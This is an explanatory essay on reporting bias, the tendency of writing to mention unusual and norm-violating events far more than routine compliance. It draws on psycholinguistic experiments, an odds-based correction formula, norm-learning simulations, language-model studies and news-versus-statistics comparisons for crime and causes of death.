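# Reporting bias toward unusual and norm-violating events in written text

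## Why ordinary conduct goes unwritten

People write far more often that someone was late than that someone was on time. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "was late" appears roughly fifteen times as often as "was on time". Some of those phrases will refer to the hour rather than a person, but the ratio clearly doesn't reflect how often people are late. Gordon and Van Durme, two computer scientists who studied how programs might learn everyday facts by reading, made this comparison in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They doubted that how often a statement appears is much of a guide to how often the thing it describes happens.

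Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens or is true and how often text mentions it. It matters to anyone who uses a corpus (a collection of texts treated as data) to study how people behave or how they think people ought to behave. Examples of corpora include news archives, novels, advice forums and the text that developers use to train language models.

A norm is a standard of conduct that a group shares in some situation. Two kinds are easily confused: a descriptive norm is what most people in the group do, and an injunctive norm is what most of them approve or disapprove of. Suppose nearly everyone in an office arrives ten minutes late for the Monday meeting, and nearly everyone, latecomers included, thinks this is bad. Lateness is the descriptive norm there and punctuality is the injunctive norm, so an employee who arrives ten minutes late complies with the first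 and violates the second. Someone who read only the staff's complaints would learn that they disapprove of lateness, but could not tell how common it is.

### Why writers leave things out

Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two duties that writers feel toward their readers. One is to be informative without being tedious. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that conversation rests on cooperation and set out four maxims that speakers expect one another to follow. As Krause and Vossen (2024) summarize them in *The Gricean Maxims in NLP*, a contribution should be true, relevant and clear, and the maxim of quantity requires it to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A reader who learns that a friend went to a restaurant already assumes that the friend ordered, ate and paid. Psychologists and linguists call the usual sequence of events in a familiar activity a script.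 Writers leave the script out because readers can fill it in once they know the activity.

The other duty is to be interesting, which Gordon and Van Durme regard as a psychological or social matter more than a linguistic one. Some topics hold people's attention regardless of how common they are. Nearly everyone has eyes and a spleen, and readers can take both for granted, yet eyes appear in web text several hundred times as often as spleens. Interest plausibly explains this difference, which the maxim of quantity cannot account for.

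Both causes make serious violations more likely to be written about. A reader could not have inferred a theft and probably wants to hear about it, while an ordinary purchase is easy to assume and probably of little interest. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to write down.

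Much compliance is also less likely to be written about because it consists of not doing something, such as not stealing a restaurant's cutlery or not jumping a queue. Kamath and colleagues, who studied image captions, point out that nobody who sees a photograph of a dog and a cat has a reason to write that it contains no parrots. They estimated that only about 0.1 percent of captions in LAION, a web-scale collection of images with accompanying text, describe a real absence in the picture. The same difficulty applies to accounts of conduct. People are refraining from countless things at any moment, and a writer needs some reason to mention one of them. The most likely reason is that somebody expected the opposite.

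### Exceptions to the rule

Gordon and Van Durme propose five hypotheses about what gets reported, which they support with examples but do not test. They acknowledge that a full account would need data on how often the things people write about occur in the real world.

The hypothesis is that the more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the main point of an utterance. People don't normally mention "the man with two legs" or write "I paid for the book and then I owned it". After a crash, a driver may well mention that the car was a write-off, because crashes vary in the damage they do. The hypothesis is limited to the main point because people still convey expected facts while making a different point. For example, someone who complains that both legs hurt also conveys that people have two.

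Writers can report something expected if it matters enough to readers. A report on forest fires in California will include the homes destroyed and the people killed or injured, even when such losses surprise no one, but will probably omit the chipmunks and deer. Hair colour is a milder example. People mention brown hair more often than red even though brown is common, but red still gets far more than its share of mentions. Similarly, writers report compliance with norms when readers care enough about it. For example, newspapers cover an orderly handover of power after an election even in countries where everyone expected one.

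Unusual events often go unreported when they are trivial. A scratch on the left bicep may be less common than a pregnancy, but hardly anyone reports the scratch. Petty violations, such as crossing an empty street against the light, presumably go unreported too. If so, a corpus can over-represent grave violations while under-representing petty ones, and a single correction for "violations" would be wrong for both.

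The distortion also varies with genre. Sports pages over-report matches relative to crimes, while celebrity tabloids and financial newspapers over-report other subjects. Some knowledge, such as that solid objects persist or that one cannot grab what is out of reach, is rarely written down because people learn it before they can speak or by handling things. Some rules of conduct probably go unwritten too. When a rule is so basic that almost no adult breaks it, there are few violations to report and no reason to report compliance, so a corpus contains almost nothing about either.

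### What readers infer from a routine act

Grice was unsure whether saying too much does any real harm. If it did none, the maxim of quantity would be a weak reason to leave routine acts unmentioned. Experiments with readers suggest that it sometimes does harm, because mentioning a routine act can make it stop looking routine to them.

Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022) wrote 24 short stories about familiar activities for *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*. In one of them, John, who often goes to the grocery store near his apartment, comes home with groceries and chats with his roommate Susan. She then tells a third roommate that John has just come back from the store, and adds, "He paid the cashier!" Participants rated how often they thought John usually pays when he goes shopping, on a slider from "never" (0) to "always" (100). Other participants rated the same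 story without Susan's remark, as a baseline. The three versions of the experiment, with 700 people in each, differed only in the form of the remark. The table gives average ratings for the routine acts across the stories.

| Form of the remark | Rating without it | Rating with it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He paid the cashier!" | 85.8 | 72.4 | 13.4 |
| "Oh yeah, and he paid the cashier." | 84.7 | 73.8 | 10.9 |
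| "He paid the cashier." | 85.6 | 80.3 | 5.3 |

Two controls suggest that neither the exclamation mark nor the mere mention of an act explains the drop in ratings. When the story began by saying that John is typically broke and doesn't usually pay, the exclaimed remark barely moved the rating (48.0 to 45.7), since it was now new information for the listener. When Susan said instead that John got some apples, which shoppers do only sometimes, the rating for apple-buying did not fall, and it rose from 41.1 to 46.5 when her remark ended with a full stop. The more routine readers considered an act, the more its rating tended to drop when someone mentioned it.

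The full-stop version is the most relevant to a corpus, because most written sentences carry no special emphasis, and its ratings fell by only about five points in a hundred. But averages of this kind obscure differences among readers. Ryzhova, Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *What inferences do people actually make upon encountering informationally redundant utterances?*, repeated the exclamation-mark version with 193 people and asked them to explain each rating. The average rating fell from 85.7 to 72.6, close to the earlier result. Among the 80 participants who drew the inference in at least four of their six stories, it fell from 84.6 to 50.5. Another 51 mostly did not draw the inference, and their ratings stayed at about 88. The rest were inconsistent.

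In the restaurant story, a friend reports that Mary, a journalist, ate at a restaurant. One reader in the first group explained that if the friend thought this worth mentioning, perhaps Mary doesn't always eat at restaurants and sometimes goes to interview people. In 71 cases, readers noticed the oddity, considered the inference and rejected it, but still gave ratings as high as those of people who had noticed nothing. The ratings therefore understate how often a stated routine strikes readers as strange.

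Ryzhova (2026) divides the inference into steps in *Factors that affect derivation of atypicality inferences in humans*. The reader notices that a remark about an ordinary act adds nothing, takes this as a sign of something unusual, lowers their estimate of how typical the act is for that person, and looks for circumstances in which the remark would make sense. Individual readers' tendency to draw the inference was stable over about two months, and a second task that loaded attention or memory did not reliably affect it. People with stronger reasoning skills were somewhat more likely to draw the inference, which fits the idea that finding circumstances to explain the remark takes some invention.

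Writing that someone paid the bill can suggest that paying was unusual for them. Writers therefore have a reason beyond saving words to leave ordinary compliance out. Researchers also cannot correct for the bias by counting the sentences that do state compliance, because those sentences probably come disproportionately from situations in which compliance was in doubt.

Participants rated John, not shoppers in general, and the experiments give no reason to think they concluded that most people don't pay or that not paying is acceptable. The inference depends on the general rule that shoppers pay, since without it Susan's remark would not be odd. Mentioning a routine act also doesn't always imply that it is unusual for that person. Kravtchenko and Demberg note that writers mention such acts to mark time ("After she entered the restaurant...") or to add a surprising detail, as when John pays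 the cashier with euros instead of dollars.

### How the bias reaches a program

Human readers can fill in what a writer left out because they know the script, but a program that learns from text may lack that knowledge. Gordon and Van Durme worked with Knext, a program that analyses the grammar of sentences and turns them into general claims, such as that a person may have eyes. People who build such programs have typically assumed that claims that turn up more often are more likely to be true. This can work well enough. For example, Knext extracted 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the reverse. But the assumption works badly when writers had a reason to leave something out.

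The best-known mishap of this kind involved Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give a computer common sense. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001) describes staff typing in assertions by hand to cover what "the author of an article assumes the reader already knows". In a remark that Gordon and Van Durme quote, Lenat recalled that Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people from earlier times in its records were famous. Every one of those records may have been correct, but nobody had thought to enter the farmhands and laundresses of 1850. Because people entered these facts by hand, the episode also shows that the bias does not depend on automatic reading. It arises wherever people choose what is worth recording and a program treats their choices as a fair sample.

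In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, developers run the model over a very large corpus and repeatedly adjust its internal numerical settings so that it gets better at predicting the next word, or a missing one, from the words around it. In later stages, called post-training, they shape how the model behaves, for instance with sample answers or scores for its own answers. The word-prediction step does not involve comparing the corpus with the world. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) names reporting bias as one reason such a model might fail to learn which events are common.

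Their own tests covered five pretrained models released between 2018 and 2023. The models almost always gave a higher probability to a teacher buying a laptop than to a laptop buying a teacher. They less consistently rated a nanny tutoring a boy as more likely than a boy tutoring a nanny. Reporting bias would help produce that pattern, since writers have much more reason to describe unlikely events than impossible ones. The models' scores also depended on surface features of the sentences, so reporting bias is not the only possible explanation.

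More text of the same kind is unlikely to help. Kamath and colleagues tested models that learn from images and captions on four things that caption writers tend to omit: counts, spatial relations, temporal order and negation. Larger training sets, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not by themselves produce these abilities, which is what one would expect if caption writers keep omitting the same things. Changing the instructions did affect what people wrote. Annotators describing the same photographs mentioned two to three times as many counts and spatial relations under the instructions for two newer datasets as under those for an older one. They could see these details all along, but had left them out because the task did not call for them.

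## Working out which conclusions the bias damages

Reporting bias doesn't affect some uses of a corpus. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of a program that analyses the grammar of sentences. It relies on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" in writing, so it doesn't matter how often cats actually meow. Learning about norms from a corpus is harder, because some conclusions about norms depend heavily on how often people do things and others hardly at all.

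### The odds formula

Let v be the share of acts that violate a norm. Let k be the over-reporting factor: the chance that someone writes about a violation, divided by the chance that someone writes about an act of compliance. The odds of violation in life, meaning the number of violations for each act of compliance, are v / (1 − v). The odds in text are k times as high:

odds in text = k × v / (1 − v)

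Suppose 100,000 people accept dinner invitations and 2,000 of them (v = 2%) don't turn up. People write about one in 50 of the no-shows and one in 10,000 of the guests who come, so k = 200. That gives 40 written mentions of no-shows and about 10 of guests who came. About 80% of the mentions are of violations, although 98% of guests keep the norm.

A researcher who has only those 50 mentions can run the formula backwards, by dividing the odds in text (about 4.1) by k and turning the result back into a share. But the researcher first has to assume a value for k, and the answer depends on it:

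| Assumed k | Estimated share of guests who don't turn up |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 80% |
| 100 | 3.9% |
| 200 | 2.0% |
| 400 | 1.0% |

We can't tell from the mentions which row is right, because they supply only the odds in text and the formula has two unknowns. A corpus ten times the size would make the 80% figure more precise, but it wouldn't make any value of k more plausible. To choose between the rows, someone has to count no-shows another way, for instance by asking a sample of hosts.

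When k is high, changes in the true rate are also harder to see in the text. If no-shows doubled to 4% while k stayed at 200, their share of the mentions would rise only from 80% to 89%. The formula also assumes that each act gets at most one mention. If one scandal produces dozens of articles, k has to be the ratio of average mentions per act.

The same arithmetic applies to studies that deliberately over-sample rare outcomes. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) use data on 303,814 pairings of countries in particular years, of which only 1,042 were at war. They show that a researcher can keep all the wars, draw a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, and still estimate how likely war is. With equal numbers of each, k would be about 291. To correct for the over-sampling, the researcher subtracts the logarithm of k from the constant term of the statistical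 model. This works because the researcher drew the sample and knows how common war is overall, but nobody knows the rate at which writers chose dinner guests to write about.

King and Zeng's method suggests that little outside information is necessary. The overall rate can come from a census or from a random sample that records only the outcome, so a count of the guests who turned up would be enough, without any details about them. If the researcher knows only that k lies between 100 and 400, the estimate in the dinner example should be a range from 1.0% to 3.9%.

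Comparisons can be valid even when k is unknown. If k is the same for younger and older guests, it cancels out, and the ratio between their odds of not turning up is the same in text as in life. But King and Zeng warn against selecting the two outcomes in different ways, such as by comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The two groups also differ in their inclination to seek medical care, so the comparison mixes that difference with the difference in disease. If people enjoy complaining about the young, younger guests will look less reliable in text even if they turn up just as often. Comparing a tabloid with a financial newspaper carries the same risk, since each has its own k.

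### Four things a learner may want to know

A person or program might use a corpus to learn how often people follow a rule, what they approve of, how much they agree with one another and how strongly they feel, or which rules exist. The bias most directly damages estimates of how often people follow a rule, as the dinner example shows.

The bias does less damage to conclusions about approval, because people who report violations often blame the violator. If 36 of the 40 people who wrote about no-shows complained about the guest, a reader has some evidence that people disapprove, and that evidence doesn't depend on how many guests stayed away. The danger is that a reader will treat what is common in text as normal and therefore acceptable. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and Diaz, 2026) proposes that people choose how to act by completing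 familiar patterns, in effect asking what someone like them would do in such a situation. A learner that did this with the dinner mentions alone would have four examples of staying away for every example of turning up, and could learn which to copy only from the complaints.

Agreement is harder to judge, because people have more reason to discuss a case when they disagree about it. The odds formula works here too, with "contested" in place of "violation". Suppose people disagree about only 5% of everyday situations but are 20 times as likely to write about those. About half of the situations in the corpus would then be contested, and the group would look far more divided than it is. But if people write only about violations that appal nearly everyone, a reader will overestimate both how severe and how united the group is.

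Some evidence suggests that severity affects what people pass on. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (2020), Molho, Tybur and colleagues asked 257 people in the Netherlands to report, over two weeks, any behaviour they came across that they considered immoral, unacceptable or improper. The participants reported 1,507 violations, and were more likely to tell a third person about those they thought were more wrong, but slightly less likely to confront the offender. Most of this talk was presumably spoken. If people choose what to write about in a similar way, written accounts will over-represent serious violations as well as violations in general.

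Inferring whether a rule exists is a different problem, because no value of k can correct a count of zero. When nobody breaks a rule or discusses it, a corpus looks the same as if there were no rule. Holleman (1973), in *Trouble-Cases and Trouble-less Cases in the Study of Customary Law*, describes meeting this problem when he studied unwritten law in the 1940s among Shona communities in what is now Zimbabwe. Their rules forbade marriage between blood relatives, however distant, and between most kinds of in-laws. Holleman found so few breaches that he could not have worked out the principles from them. Disputes about land were also rare, yet people had little doubt about who should give way to whom. He had to learn the land rules by watching ordinary practice and asking people about hypothetical disputes.

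An earlier conversation in Zululand shows how easily such a rule stays hidden. A group of men told Holleman that a husband could sell a goat his wife had earned without her consent being sought. When he asked for an example, they said it never happened, because a man who did that would be like a rogue stealing from his wife. A husband who wanted to live in peace discussed these things with her first. That expectation seems to have governed what husbands did, and it came out only because Holleman asked for an example.

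Learners tend to assume that an act is allowed when no rule they have learned covers it. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, taught people rules and then asked about acts that the rules didn't cover. People who had learned prohibitions tended to conclude that anything else was allowed. One participant reasoned that if a certain barn was off limits, "there would be a rule specifying that". But people who had learned permissions tended to conclude that anything else was forbidden, though in two of the experiments their answers did not differ reliably from chance.

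This is sensible if a teacher has chosen the rules, since a good teacher would have mentioned the barn. A corpus full of complaints may resemble a list of prohibitions, but nobody compiled it to be complete. It is most likely to omit rules so settled that people neither break nor discuss them.

### The case for learning from violations

Reporting bias arguably helps anyone who wants to learn rules. Compliance looks the same whether people are following a rule or merely have a habit. The difference shows in how they react when somebody does otherwise, and a corpus contains plenty of such reactions.

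*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates the point with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers for their arrows, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. They also make far more arrows than they need, carrying 402 on nine foraging trips and using only nine of them. One man makes very long arrows with brightly coloured feathers, and the others mock him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider the mockery better evidence of a rule than the practices' lack of practical purpose, which an observer might attribute to inefficient technique.

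The idea is old in the study of law. In *The Cheyenne Way* (1941), the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn and the anthropologist E. Adamson Hoebel built a method around disputes, which they called "trouble-cases". They thought such cases were "the safest main road into the discovery of law", a phrase Holleman quotes. In *Limitations of the Case Method in the Study of Tribal Law*, Gluckman honours Hoebel for insisting that researchers record and study trouble-cases.

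King and Zeng show that when an outcome is rare, each additional case of it usually improves an estimate more than another ordinary case does. A researcher studying war can therefore leave out most cases of peace, but still needs some for comparison. King and Zeng advise starting with about as many of these as there are wars and rarely collecting more than two to five times that number.

Computational models that learn norms from sanctions (acts of punishment or disapproval) usually have that comparison built in. In one simulation from *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents plant and eat berries of three colours and can zap one another with a punishing beam. The berries grow faster when most are the same colour. Each agent trains a classifier to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour, and earns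 a small reward for zapping in line with the prediction. Groups of these agents settled on one colour more than groups of ordinary learning agents did, and earned more total reward.

The agents receive a record of every occasion on which one of them could have zapped another, including those when it held back, which the model counts as approval. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to driving, where every moment that a driver within earshot doesn't honk is a small sign that nothing is wrong. A corpus contains the honks but very few of the moments when nobody honked.

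Their work also shows that a successful rule can remove the evidence for itself, because once agents stop doing something that others punish, the classifier gets no new examples of it. In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the researchers kept training the classifiers throughout, and the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell. They could not establish the cause, but one explanation they suggest is that the classifiers lost the ability to classify behaviour that no longer occurred, which allowed it to come back.

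Petty rules might make up for some of this. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) suggests that agents' ability to learn norms may depend on how often they see others break them, and that rules with no practical point give agents more practice in punishing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran simulations in which members of a group know its rules but are unsure how many of the others will enforce them. When pointless rules were easy to maintain, groups with many of them coped better with false signs that enforcement had declined, and broke up sooner when it really had, because members had more chances to see who would punish. Readers of a corpus probably get fewer of those chances, because writers tend to leave out petty violations.

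### When blame misleads

The argument from violations works best when a report states what the offender did wrong and when people who saw nothing wrong would have been just as likely to say so, but often neither is true.

People often punish without explaining why. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models cope with this. A newcomer run by a small language model joins a group of agents discussing difficult exam questions. The group follows an arbitrary hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble", and answers anyone who breaks it with "No response." The newcomer can watch the others and has a good reason to fit in, since their reasoning improves its answers. With only a memory of past discussions, the newcomer largely failed to learn the rules, even when it was run by a much stronger model. Adding components for inferring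 norms helped, but unevenly.

When the other agents also had irrelevant habits, the newcomer copied those along with the rule. In one case the rule required a single symbol, but the learned version also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Components that compared punished messages with accepted ones copied somewhat fewer habits, but still copied some.

Written complaints are usually more explicit than a refusal to answer, so a reader of text has an easier task than the newcomer did. But a stated reason may be only approximate. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) separates explicit norms, such as laws and proverbs, from implicit ones that a community enforces but cannot put exactly into words.

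Many violations draw no visible reaction. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, had actors drop either a coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish in front of 404 lone passengers at two railway stations in Cologne. Passengers reprimanded the actor in 14.9% of cases for the cup and 14.4% for the bag, although people surveyed at the stations considered the bag worse. Among those surveyed who were bothered but would not have intervened, 54% gave fear of retaliation as the reason for the cup and 67% for the bag.

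A learner that counted silence as approval, as the berry-planting agents do, would conclude that about 85% of passengers had no objection to littering. The true share was probably lower. In half the cases the actor then dropped some books, and only about 12% of passengers helped to pick them up, compared with 43% in an earlier experiment at the same place in which the actor had not littered. Some of the silent passengers evidently disapproved, but an account of who said what would leave them out. The learner also could not tell from the number of reprimands which offence people thought worse.

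The people who do speak up are also not a random sample. In the Dutch diaries, people confronted the offender in 35% of cases and told someone else in 44%. Confrontation was more likely when the participant was the victim, had more power than the offender, or cared more about the offender's welfare. A collection of public rebukes would therefore overrepresent the views of victims and of people with more power than the offender.

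In the worst case, the people who voice a judgment are a small minority. Suppose one person in ten objects to some act, the rest don't mind it, and the objectors are 50 times as likely to write about it. About 85% of the written judgments would condemn the act. The blame is sincere and reflects a norm that some people hold, but it is not the group's injunctive norm, because most of the group doesn't care.

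Some rule-breakers are admired, which makes their punishment hard to interpret. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, give the example of universities that suspended student protesters in 2024. Some observers concluded that the protests had violated campus norms. Others concluded that university leaders were biased, and did not change their minds about the protests. In the first experiment, 358 people read about an authority who either punished an unfamiliar act, such as "daxing", or let it go. Punishment made the act seem considerably more wrong when participants believed the authority cared about justice. The effect was about half as large when they believed the authority did not particularly care.

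Repeating the punishment did not always help. In another experiment, one group initially believed that daxing was wrong and another that it was harmless. Both read about an authority who harshly punished four people for it. The groups' ratings of its wrongness still ended about two points apart on a seven-point scale, and they now also disagreed about the authority's motives. A corpus with hundreds of reports of punishment may therefore provide little evidence about whether the public thinks the act is wrong. A reader can even miss a rule if most of the writers sympathize with the offender and blame whoever enforced it.

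A judgment can also rest on something that nobody mentions. Holleman followed a land dispute in which a man he calls M had prepared to farm a plot that another man, N, had left eight to ten years earlier. N objected that he meant to return. Holleman had already described this situation to several groups as a hypothetical, and all had agreed that the former occupier's claim would prevail, particularly if a family grave lay nearby, as one did here. But the headman let M keep the plot because N had never told him of his plans. The same people then told Holleman that the decision was right.

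Months later, Holleman's assistant came back from a beer party where N had caused trouble, and reported people there saying that N was a difficult neighbour and nobody had wanted him back. This was the only such case in the area that had reached a recognized court, so a researcher relying on disputes would have got the rule backwards. Holleman was suspicious because he knew of several undisputed cases in which a newcomer had given way to a returning occupier.

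The Awá arrow-maker may be a similar case. He was also the only man who did not socialize with the rest of the village, and he may have been mocked as much for that as for his feathers. Writers are most likely to leave out ordinary conduct, but Holleman concluded that where disputes are rare, ordinary conduct is needed to check what the disputes suggest.

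## Measuring the bias in web text and news

Estimating k, the over-reporting factor, requires event counts from a source that doesn't depend on whether a writer found the events interesting, such as an agency, hospital or survey. The researcher chooses two or more kinds of event with such counts, counts how often a corpus mentions each kind, and divides mentions by events. This ratio rises with the size of the corpus, so the researcher divides one kind's ratio by another's to cancel out the size. The result estimates how much more attention the first kind gets per event.

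### Crashes, murders and hugs

Gordon and Van Durme compared US crash statistics for 2006 with how often phrases such as "car crash" and "car accident" appeared in the same web text in which they counted mentions of late and punctual people. The last column gives the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
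| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

Each plane crash got about 18,000 times as many mentions as each car crash, and each motorcycle crash got nearly seven times as many. Plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions in total as motorcycle crashes, even though there were over 1,200 motorcycle crashes for every plane crash.

The values in the last column can exceed one, so they are not the probability that someone writes about a crash. Web pages also discuss crashes from other years, other countries and films. Even if nine in ten mentions of plane crashes were of that kind, and every mention of a car crash referred to a real American one from 2006, planes would still get about 1,800 times as much attention as cars. The sevenfold gap between motorcycles and cars is much less certain, because a tenfold error could erase it.

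Gordon and Van Durme's counts of verbs are harder to interpret. "Murdered" appears 2,843,529 times and "hugged" 610,040 times; "was late" appears 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. People hug far more often than they murder, so murder is clearly over-reported relative to hugging, but the size of the bias is unknown because nobody has counted how often people hug. If there are a million hugs for each murder, murder is over-reported by a factor of 4.7 million, and if there are a hundred million, the factor is 470 million. The estimate for lateness also depends on an assumed rate. The factor is about 140 if people are late one time in ten, and about 290 if they are late one time in twenty.

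Researchers can sometimes set a lower bound on the bias without counting the real events. Most races have at least as many losers as winners, yet "won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, so a win must be at least six times as likely to be mentioned as a loss. The same reasoning works for any norm that people keep more often than they break. If fewer than half of arrivals are late, k for lateness is above 15.

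Even the measured frequency of an event in text depends on the tool. The program Knext extracted 31,168 instances of the claim that a person may be late and 14 of the claim that a person may be on time. That ratio is over 2,200, compared with 15 from the phrase counts. The web text has almost four times as many instances of "murdered" as of "breathed", but Knext extracted more than twice as many claims about breathing as about murder, partly because it discards claims about murder that don't include a victim. Knext also processed a different set of texts, so the tool may not account for the whole difference.

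### What editors choose

News is easier to check than web text in general, because governments count deaths and crimes. The way news is selected is also unusually well studied. Media researchers use the term "news values" for the criteria by which editors and reporters decide what is worth covering. An event is more likely to be covered if it is surprising or harmful, affects many people, comes with striking pictures, or has a victim the audience will sympathize with. Bad news usually outnumbers good news, partly because it attracts readers. *An Exploratory Case Study on Data Breach Journalism* (2024) notes that many journalism textbooks defend the habit of reporting crime and conflict.

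These criteria favour violations, but some kinds much more than others. MediaSmarts' *Crime news norms and practices* describes a 21-second shoplifting video that led to 309 published pieces in a month. A $4.5 million settlement over unpaid wages at the pharmacy chain Walgreens got almost no general news coverage. Newsrooms also rely heavily on police and prosecutors for information, which favours coverage of the kinds of wrongdoing those officials handle. Someone who learned norms from this coverage would read far more about shoplifting than about underpaying shop workers.

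The most recent comparison for causes of death is Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), which covers US deaths in 2023 and that year's articles in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News's website. It includes 15 causes, which accounted for 76% of all deaths. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths from these causes and got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and the share for terrorism, which killed 16 people, was over 18,000 times its share of deaths. Results were similar across the three outlets despite their different politics, and also in a check on more than 200 American outlets.

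Adding or removing a cause of death changes multiples like these, because they compare shares of a list, but it doesn't change the ratio between two causes. Heart disease caused 29% of the deaths and got 2.8% of the New York Times coverage, a multiple of about 0.1. A death by homicide therefore got roughly 450 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease.

Our World in Data attributes much of this to novelty. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a daily headline about it would never change, whereas each murder has its own victim and story. It also cites earlier research in which changes in death rates explained only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage. An increase in articles about a kind of wrongdoing is therefore weak evidence that the wrongdoing is becoming more common.

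The factor of 450 isn't quite a value of k, although homicide breaks a norm and heart disease does not. The act of compliance that corresponds to a murder is something like a quarrel that ends without a killing, and no agency counts such quarrels. Crime figures have the same gap, since police record thefts but not the times people left other people's property alone. Comparing crime news with crime figures shows how attention varies from one violation to another.

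*Media Disparity?* (Dorn, 2025) compares front-page crime stories in three Central Arkansas newspapers with official crime records for the area. Violent crimes were 11% of recorded crimes but between 57% and 84% of front-page crime stories in 2024, depending on the newspaper. By the odds formula, a violent crime was roughly 11 to 42 times as likely as a non-violent one to produce a front-page story. Dorn also rated 97% of the 412 stories as neutral in tone. If that is typical, crime reports describe many violations but contain little explicit blame, which makes them weaker evidence of what people disapprove of.

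The measured size of a reporting bias depends on whether it is calculated from odds or shares. The journalism professor Thomas Hestermann (2022) examined German television and newspaper reports on violent crime from 2021. Among those that gave a suspect's origin, 87.5% concerned foreigners, who made up 30.6% of suspects in the police statistics for 2020. Hestermann published the ratio of the odds, 15.9, whereas the ratio of the shares is 2.9. DW's *German media bias falsely inflates crime by foreigners* (2025) reports on the same team's study of January to April 2025, in which foreign suspects appeared about three times as often as their share of the police statistics would predict. This figure is comparable to the 2.9, not the 15.9, so it does not show a fall in the bias, which in Hestermann's view had never been so high.

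The 2021 figure also combines the decision to report a crime with the decision to mention the suspect's origin. Reporters may leave out that a suspect is German because readers will assume it. In the 2025 study, the newspapers Die Welt and taz gave a suspect's origin only when the suspect was foreign, so a ratio of foreign to German suspects can't be calculated from their reports. Comparing coverage of two similar events avoids this problem. In early 2025 a young Afghan man allegedly drove into a crowd in Munich and killed two people, and soon afterwards a German man did the same in Mannheim. German television and newspapers mentioned the Munich attack about twice as often. This is only one pair, however, and the Munich attack may have seemed more newsworthy simply because it came first.

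### Whether readers misjudge how common crime is

In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, at least 60% of Americans said there was more crime than a year earlier, even though the violent crime rate fell by nearly half over the period, according to Pew Research Center's *The link between local news coverage and Americans’ perceptions of crime* (2024). Some mistaken beliefs closely match news coverage. *Quantifying racial disparities in media representations of gun violence at scale* (Bagley, Burtner and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which a quarter of American adults thought mass shootings were the biggest cause of gun deaths, when mass shootings account for 3% of these deaths and suicides for 60%.

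Showing that news coverage causes such errors is much harder. In Pew's 2024 survey, a third of the people who often got local crime news were extremely worried about crime affecting them or their family, compared with a tenth of those who rarely got any. But worried people may seek out crime news, and people in dangerous places have reason both to worry about crime and to follow news about it.

Shi, Roche and McKenna (2019), in *Media consumption and crime trend perceptions*, tried to separate these explanations with a survey that questioned Americans three times in 2008 and 2009. When they compared people with one another, those who consumed more newspaper and television news were more likely to think crime was rising. The link disappeared when they controlled for people's earlier beliefs or compared each person's answers over time. They concluded that earlier research probably overstated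 the effect. Their result is evidence against a strong effect, but it isn't decisive, because few people change their news habits much in a year or two, and comparisons between individuals would miss any influence that reaches everyone, for example through conversation.

The best evidence for a causal effect comes from Italy, where digital television arrived in different places at different times. Mastrorocco and Minale used this as a natural experiment in *News Media and Crime Perceptions*. Where digital television reduced people's exposure to channels that reported a lot of crime, people became less concerned about crime. Viewers did not decide when the signal reached them, so worried people choosing to watch crime news is unlikely to explain the pattern. But concern about crime is different from an estimate of its frequency, since someone can know that burglary is rare and still rank it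 among the country's worst problems.

The evidence for an effect is weaker when people estimate frequencies directly. A press release from the Technical University of Munich (Becker, 2024) describes Thorsten Pachur's re-analysis of three studies of how common people think various causes of death are. Whether people overestimated or underestimated a cause did not depend on whether it was dramatic. Deaths among people they knew had more influence on their estimates. Pachur accepts that the media can influence how people see risks, but rejects the assumption that skewed coverage must produce skewed estimates.

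Beliefs about crime also have many other sources. *Perception and Reality* (Lopez and Graham, 2026) reports that from 2005 to 2024, an average of 69% of Americans said crime was rising nationally, although it fell in nearly every year. Fewer said it was rising in their own area, as one would expect if people learn about their neighbourhood from living in it and about the country from the news. But in Lopez and Graham's statistical models, people were also more likely to think crime was rising if a member of their household had been a victim, and less likely if they approved of the president or thought it was a good time to find a job. Beliefs also responded to large changes in the homicide rate.

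*Explaining Misperceptions of Crime* reports experiments in which people readily changed their minds about crime when they saw accurate statistics, but less readily when the statistics appeared in a typical crime story.

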